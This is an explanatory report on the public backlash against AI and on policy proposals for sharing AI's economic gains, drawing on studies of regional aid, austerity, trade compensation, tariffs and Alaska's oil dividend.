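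This support did not seem to come from anger at AI companies. People who distrusted technology companies were no more likely to want regulation than people who trusted them, and left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar views. Those who thought AI was risky were keener on regulation. This suggests that advocates of careful safety rules don't need to stir up hostility towards the rich to win support. But the questions were about AI at work, in policing and in war, so the answers don't show how people would judge more technical rules, such as tests for whether a model can help design a virus.

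Restrictions on data centres are poorly targeted as safety rules. A county ban on data centres applies equally to a building that trains a dangerous model and one that stores hospital records. The model's developer can still train it in another state, with no new duty to test it. A strict national moratorium would do more, since advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, but it would slow useful and dangerous systems alike. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the danger more directly, though Reason argues that its definitions are broad enough to outlaw today's AI.

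The RAISE Act, the New York law that Bores wrote, is much narrower. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Hochul signed it in December 2025, before most of the fights over data centres, so those fights did little to bring it about. Anger over electricity bills may make the next such law easier to pass, because legislators now know that voters want action on AI. But legislators may also be able to satisfy those voters by blocking a data centre, without passing a safety law.

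## Whether sharing the gains would reduce the backlash

Opponents of AI have so far won restrictions rather than money. But several politicians and AI executives now propose giving the public a share of the gains, partly because they hope people will then let the technology spread. No country has tried this with AI. The closest evidence comes from European regional aid, British benefit cuts and American help for people hurt by trade.

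### Regional aid and populist votes

The European Union gives its most generous regional aid to places where GDP per person is below 75% of the EU average. Between 2007 and 2013, five regions in southern Italy qualified. *Populist Voting and Losers’ Discontent* (Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, 2022) compared towns just inside the border of this area with towns just outside. The two groups had similar economies, voting histories and exposure to imports, immigration, robots and spending cuts. Towns inside the border received about €125 per person a year from the aid, or 0.7% of local GDP per person.

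The researchers scored each party on how strongly it attacked the establishment, then averaged the scores in each town, weighted by votes at the 2013 general election. The aid lowered the average by about 9%. This was as large as one standard deviation, because the averages differed little between towns to begin with.

The aid doesn't seem to have won people over to the parties of government. Populist parties lost votes in the aided towns, but other parties didn't gain any. In an earlier version of the research, summarised on VoxEU, the aid also reduced turnout by 9 percentage points. Many people who might have voted for populists probably stayed at home, which doesn't necessarily mean they were less discontented.

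Gold and Lehr (2025), in *Paying Off Populism*, tested the same policy in up to 27 countries, using European Parliament elections from 1999 to 2019. They compared regions just below the 75% line with regions just above it, and also followed regions that lost their aid in 2007, after poorer countries had joined the EU and lowered the average. Aid cut the far right's vote share by about 2.5 points but did not change the far left's. Survey respondents in aided regions also reported more trust in democratic institutions. Aided regions received only about €150 more per person a year than other regions in 2014–2020.

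The effect is not universal. Gold and Lehr cite a study of the Brexit referendum that found EU aid to parts of Wales made no difference to the vote on average, though it reduced hostility to the EU where it had improved the job market. The lack of any effect on the far left also matters, since a revolt against AI's owners could come from that side.

The European aid went to places that were falling behind, and the studies compare those places with their neighbours. By contrast, a national AI dividend that paid every American the same amount would make a struggling town richer without narrowing the dollar gap between its incomes and San Francisco's.

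### What happened when Britain cut benefits

From 2010 the British government cut welfare sharply. By 2015 district-level spending per person had fallen by 23.4% in real terms, with cuts ranging from 6.2% to 46.3%. One set of benefit reforms cost the average working-age adult about £440 a year. Fetzer (2019), in *Austerity caused Brexit*, reports that the loss ranged from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool.

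*Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2018) found that support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, grew faster in districts with deeper austerity cuts, but only after the cuts took effect. The average cut raised UKIP's vote share by 3.58 percentage points in the 2014 European elections and by 11.62 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum.

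Fetzer then used the close link between UKIP votes and Leave votes to estimate that Leave's share could have been up to 9.51 points lower without austerity. His 2019 summary gives a figure of at least 6 points, and LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019) gives 6 to 11. Any of these reductions would have reversed the referendum result. But the calculation assumes that people whom the cuts pushed towards UKIP were as likely to vote Leave as its other supporters. The abstract of the published version of *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* is worded more cautiously, describing "a significant association".

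The evidence on individuals is more convincing, because Fetzer could follow the same people from year to year. One reform, known as the bedroom tax, cut housing benefit for social housing tenants with a spare bedroom, and those who lost money moved towards UKIP afterwards. People hit by the reforms also became more likely to think that officials didn't care about them and that they had no say in what the government did, so losing money can lead people to feel they have no say.

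Albanese and colleagues point out that extra spending may not reduce populism even if cuts increase it. People may react more strongly to losing £440 than to gaining it. If so, the British case is a better argument for protecting existing benefits than for adding an AI dividend. AI could lead governments to cut those benefits if it shrinks the wages they tax.

A backlash against spending cuts can also be expensive. The reforms were supposed to save about £18.9 billion a year. Fetzer cites an estimate that Brexit had already cost Britain £19.3 billion in lost output by the end of 2017.

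### Aid for workers who lost jobs to imports

The United States has a programme for this purpose, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers retraining and income support to workers if the government certifies that they lost their jobs to imports. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, matched eight years of records on layoffs at individual workplaces with changes in the president's share of the vote. Voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs. Margalit also found that the punishment between 2000 and 2004 was milder in areas where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for help.

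This is encouraging, but areas that obtain more aid may differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions, which can help workers apply. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, argue that compensation can also lose a government votes, because people learn from it that trade has harmed their community. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, argue that workers who wait a long time for aid lose trust in the government's ability to help them.

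Calling a payment compensation for AI could have the same drawback as trade aid, since the government would be confirming that AI does harm. A dividend paid to everyone as part-owners of the industry would avoid this, and officials wouldn't have to decide whose job AI had taken.

### Tariffs that won votes without creating jobs

Voters may also reward a government for fighting on their behalf even if they gain nothing from it. In 2018 and 2019 President Trump raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, saying this would bring back manufacturing jobs. China raised its own tariffs on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%, and the US government paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost sales.

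In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) tracked 722 local job markets. As in the studies of Chinese imports, they used each area's earlier mix of industries to measure its exposure, this time to American tariffs that protected it and foreign tariffs that hurt it.

The table shows the estimated effects for an average area, in percentage points. The middle column gives the effect on the share of people in work up to the end of 2023, and the right-hand column gives the effect on Trump's share of the two main parties' votes in 2020 and 2024.

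| | Employment | Trump's vote share |
|---|---|---|
| American tariffs | +0.07 (could be chance) | +0.81 |
| Foreign tariffs on American goods | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Farm subsidies | +0.003 | +0.04 |

Protection did no more for pay than for employment. Income per person in protected areas rose by about $157 a year at first, but roughly two-thirds of that went to business owners and other recipients of capital income, and the gain faded. Protected companies' sales revenue rose, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and the companies increased spending on machinery much more than spending on wages.

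People in tariff-protected areas still became more likely to call themselves Republicans and to vote for Trump. They don't seem to have believed the tariffs made them richer, since they were no more likely than others to report in a survey that their income had risen. In a national poll from August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that many voters valued the confrontation with China for its own sake.

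The trade war raised Trump's vote share by 1.07 percentage points in areas that Chinese imports had hit hard in the 2000s, and by 0.46 points elsewhere. But the hard-hit areas also received more than twice as much tariff protection, enough to explain nearly all of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show that voters there reacted more strongly to the same amount of protection.

The main estimate is also imprecise. Given its margin of error, the tariffs could have added anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 points to Trump's vote share. Autor and colleagues calculate that without the trade war, Trump would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 but still won the presidency by carrying Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes. That margin is too small, given the uncertainty in the estimate, to establish who would have won.

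If voters respond to AI as they did to trade, a politician who attacks the AI companies could gain more than one who quietly sends out cheques. A ban on data centres might win votes even if it didn't lower electricity bills or save any jobs. The parallel is weaker in one way, because Trump's opponent on trade was foreign. The farm subsidies also show that money can win votes. They clearly affected voting where farmers received a lot, and added little on average only because most areas received almost nothing.

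### Workers who would refuse a full salary

The evidence that welfare payments don't stop displaced workers from drifting towards populists includes research by Jane Gingrich from 2019 and by Kurer, which *What is Work For?* cites. The paper's author, Julian Jacobs, suggests that the payments replace only part of what people lose. In simplified form, his theory is

payment needed = pay + value of the job beyond pay − value of life without the job

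A woman who earns $40,000 a year might value the companionship and sense of purpose she gets from work at $10,000 a year, and the free time she would have without the job at $4,000. She would then need $46,000 a year to leave willingly. A colleague on the same salary who values those benefits of work at $2,000 and the free time at $14,000 would leave for $28,000.

Jacobs ran his survey in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. He asked people with jobs whether they would leave them for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, keeping their benefits, and then raised the offer in steps of ten percentage points. Just over half said they would leave for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less, while one in five refused even 120%.

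Refusal was about as common among low earners (21%) as among high earners (22%), so attachment to work isn't limited to the well paid. It was highest in India, at 29%, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries, but the Indian survey was conducted online and 77% of its respondents had degrees. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less money to leave, perhaps because they expected to lose the job anyway.

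Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. The company has an interest in how governments respond to job losses. The idea that money can't fully compensate people could weaken the case for taxing AI companies, but it could equally strengthen the case for slowing automation.

The question was also hypothetical and about leaving by choice. Someone who would refuse money to leave her job may still be much less angry about losing it if she keeps her income. Three-quarters of workers would have accepted their full salary or less, so for most people the difficulty is that no serious proposal offers anything close to that.

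### The main proposals

In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels divides the American proposals into two groups. Some would tax the profits and fortunes that AI creates and spend the money on the public. Others would give people a share of the ownership before the profits arrive.

A tax on capital takes a share of what companies and investors earn from their assets. A narrower version would apply only to computing hardware, such as the chips in data centres. A token tax would instead apply to the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already charge by the token, so a government could add a tax to the bill.

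Governments could spend the revenue on services or on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to each of America's roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note that trials have generally found little reduction in how much people work, but that no country has made such a scheme permanent.

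The timing of the revenue is another problem. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers whom AI can replace start losing pay before a dominant AI company earns much profit. A tax on the company's profits can't cover the workers' losses at that stage, so the government also has to tax the well-paid people who build AI. Later the profits grow large enough for the tax on them to cover the losses.

A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of everyone and could pay out part of the returns. Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock in a one-time transfer. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, and Americans would eventually receive direct payments. Sam Altman has proposed that companies above a certain size pay a 2.5% tax in shares. He told Sanders that 50% was too extreme.

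Universal basic capital would give each person a stake of their own. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, prefers individual accounts that hold a broad mix of shares, because he is wary of the government owning AI companies. Small versions already exist: the federal government has begun putting $1,000 into investment accounts for young children, and California's CalKids scheme deposits up to $1,500 for first-graders from low-income families. If $1,000 grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 after 18 years. That would help, but it is too little to replace a wage.

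OpenAI's blueprint of April 2026 draws on both groups. It proposes a public wealth fund that would give a stake to every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets". It also suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI. According to Axios, the blueprint's other ideas include taxes on automated labour and a four-day working week. Altman has lately favoured "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's computing power instead of a fixed sum of money.

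### Why one ranking puts ownership first

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model of an economy where AI eventually does all essential work. They conclude that universal basic capital would reduce inequality most reliably, followed closely by a basic income funded by capital taxes, and they rank a token tax last.

In their model, producing anything takes physical equipment, such as factories, robots and computer chips, and thinking, which either people or AI can do. The two have to grow together, because a plan is useless without machines to carry it out. Once AI can do all the thinking, software is no longer scarce, since a company can copy it onto any available chip. Equipment is still scarce, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns it.

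The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | Early in the transition | After AI does all essential work |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workers' pay | 55 | 60 |
| Income from AI software | 5 | 10 |
| Income from equipment | 40 | 930 |
| Raised by a 20% token tax | 1 | 2 |
| Raised by a 20% tax on equipment | 8 | 186 |

Revenue from the token tax doubles but falls from 1% to 0.2% of the economy, while revenue from the equipment tax grows from 8% to nearly 19%. If the government divides the equipment tax revenue equally, everyone's payment rises with the economy.

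In theory, a capital tax can equalise incomes as much as shared ownership can. When equipment earns all the income, a 50% tax paid back in equal amounts halves the gap between each person's income and the average. Growiec and colleagues prefer ownership partly because owners have more reason to fight a tax every year, by moving capital abroad, hiding its value or lobbying for a smaller basic income. A person's stake also grows automatically as the capital does. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise those short of money would sell to the rich, and the old inequality would return.

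The ranking depends on the assumption that AI software earns very little in the long run. If a few companies kept their best models to themselves and charged high prices, software would stay profitable and a token tax would keep raising money. The same companies may also own the data centres, and could then choose whether the models or the data centres appear to make the profit. The ranking also depends on the assumptions that people stay in control of AI and that AI takes over all essential work.

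The order could be different over the next few years. Growiec and colleagues say a token tax might at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because even fewer people own AI software than own other capital. Ownership also has an early advantage, because a fund that received shares today would have a claim on AI's future profits before there was much to tax.

### What a public fund would pay

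Consider a fund that holds 10% of all shares in listed American companies and pays out 4% of its value each year. Those companies were worth very roughly $70 trillion at late November 2026 share prices.

1. The fund would own 10% of $70 trillion, which is $7 trillion.
2. It would pay out 4% of that, or $280 billion a year.
3. Divided among 270 million adults, this comes to about $1,040 each.

A $10 trillion change in the companies' combined value would change the payment by about $150. At the higher share prices of late October, the payment would have been around $1,140. The fund could keep paying 4% indefinitely only if its shares returned at least that much a year after inflation.

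A sum of $1,040 is large compared with European regional aid, which shifted votes at €150 or less. But it is only about a fifth of the $4,800 a year in pay growth that Apollo estimates workers in the most exposed jobs are losing. It is also about 2% of a $50,000 salary, while most of the workers in Jacobs's survey wanted at least 70% of their salary to leave a job.

To pay each adult $1,000 a month, a fund with a 4% payout would need $81 trillion of assets, which is more than the combined value of all the country's listed companies. A one-time transfer of 2.5% of listed companies' shares would give each adult about $260 a year. Sanders's plan would take half the stock of a smaller group of companies. If those companies were worth $3 trillion in total, each adult would get about $220 a year.

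### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has a fund of this kind. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's income from oil and mineral royalties would go into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend, the first of which was $1,000.

The dividend is popular. In 1999 more than four-fifths of voters rejected a plan to spend part of the fund's earnings on running the state. But the constitution protects only the money in the fund, and politicians decide how much of the earnings to pay out. After oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, reducing it to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise of much larger dividends, and Alaskans have argued about their size ever since. Residents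 received $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

A public fund can last for decades while its payments remain easy for those in power to cut, and an AI fund would face the same risk. Alaska's fund was also easier to start, because its money came from oil on land the state already owned. An American AI fund would have to take shares from their current owners or buy them with tax money.

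Alaska's voting record doesn't show whether a dividend prevents populism. The state voted for Trump three times while paying residents a dividend, but it had voted Republican in every presidential election since 1968, long before the dividend began.

### Comparing the proposals

| | Would people notice it? | How hard is it to withdraw? | Does it give people a say? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
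| Token tax spent on services | Hardly | Easy, and the revenue may shrink | No | Users pay more for AI |
| Capital tax spent on a basic income | Yes, with every payment | Any new government can cut it | No | Owners may move capital abroad |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, if it pays a dividend | The fund is hard to raid, the dividend easier to cut | Yes, if the public controls its votes | The state profits from companies it has to regulate |
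| Universal basic capital | Yes, if people look at their accounts | Hard, because people would be losing their own property | Little, unless holders can vote | Stakes lose value when shares fall |

People can't be grateful for a benefit they don't notice. A tax on AI tokens that kept a hospital open would do real good, but few patients would connect the hospital with AI. A regular payment is easier to notice, and it is also easier to believe in than a forecast. In France, most people who wrongly expected to lose money from the carbon dividend still expected to lose after being told they would gain.

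A public fund has the best chance of answering people who object to having no say, because shares come with votes. But if the government needs AI profits to pay a popular dividend, both it and voters have a reason to oppose safety rules or taxes that would reduce those profits. This may be part of why a fund appeals to AI companies. The trading experiments suggested a similar problem, that owning shares makes people less willing to tax other owners.

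Individual accounts would be the hardest to take away, but they would give people the least control. A person whose account holds a tiny share of each of 500 companies has no practical influence over what any of them builds. To give account holders influence, the law would have to let them vote as a group, perhaps by electing someone to cast their votes at shareholder meetings.

None of these schemes would have the political appeal of a tariff unless somebody fought for it in public. Sanders's plan might therefore calm more anger than a larger fund that Congress and the companies agreed on quietly, even if his plan paid each person less. But the owners would resist his plan far more, which could stop it from passing.

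### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could test most of this with a lottery. They would recruit people in jobs exposed to AI and people in safer jobs, then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would receive nothing. The second would receive $1,000 a year in cash for five years. The third would receive the same amount as the return on AI shares they couldn't sell. The fourth would receive those shares and a real vote on how the fund used its power over the companies.

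If the cash group became as relaxed about AI as the group with votes, money would be the main concern. If only the group with votes became more relaxed, people would mainly be objecting to having no say. Researchers could also guarantee the payments by contract for half of each paid group and renew them yearly for the other half, to test whether people discount payments that might not be renewed.

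The money for such a trial may already exist. In May 2026 OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with AI and to test new ways of sharing its gains. That is enough to pay 50,000 people $1,000 a year for five years, or nearly 17,000 people in each of the three paid groups. With groups of that size, researchers could detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in support for restricting AI, which is smaller than the effect Gold and Lehr found for regional aid. An independent body would have to run the trial, because OpenAI has a stake in the results.

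Lottery winners would receive money without seeing anyone taxed to provide it, so researchers would miss whatever satisfaction voters take in the fight to tax AI's owners. And if payments change politics by reviving whole towns, a lottery would hide that effect because its winners would be scattered. If a state taxed AI's owners and paid the proceeds to its residents, researchers could run a better test by comparing towns on either side of its border over several elections, as Albanese and colleagues did in Italy.
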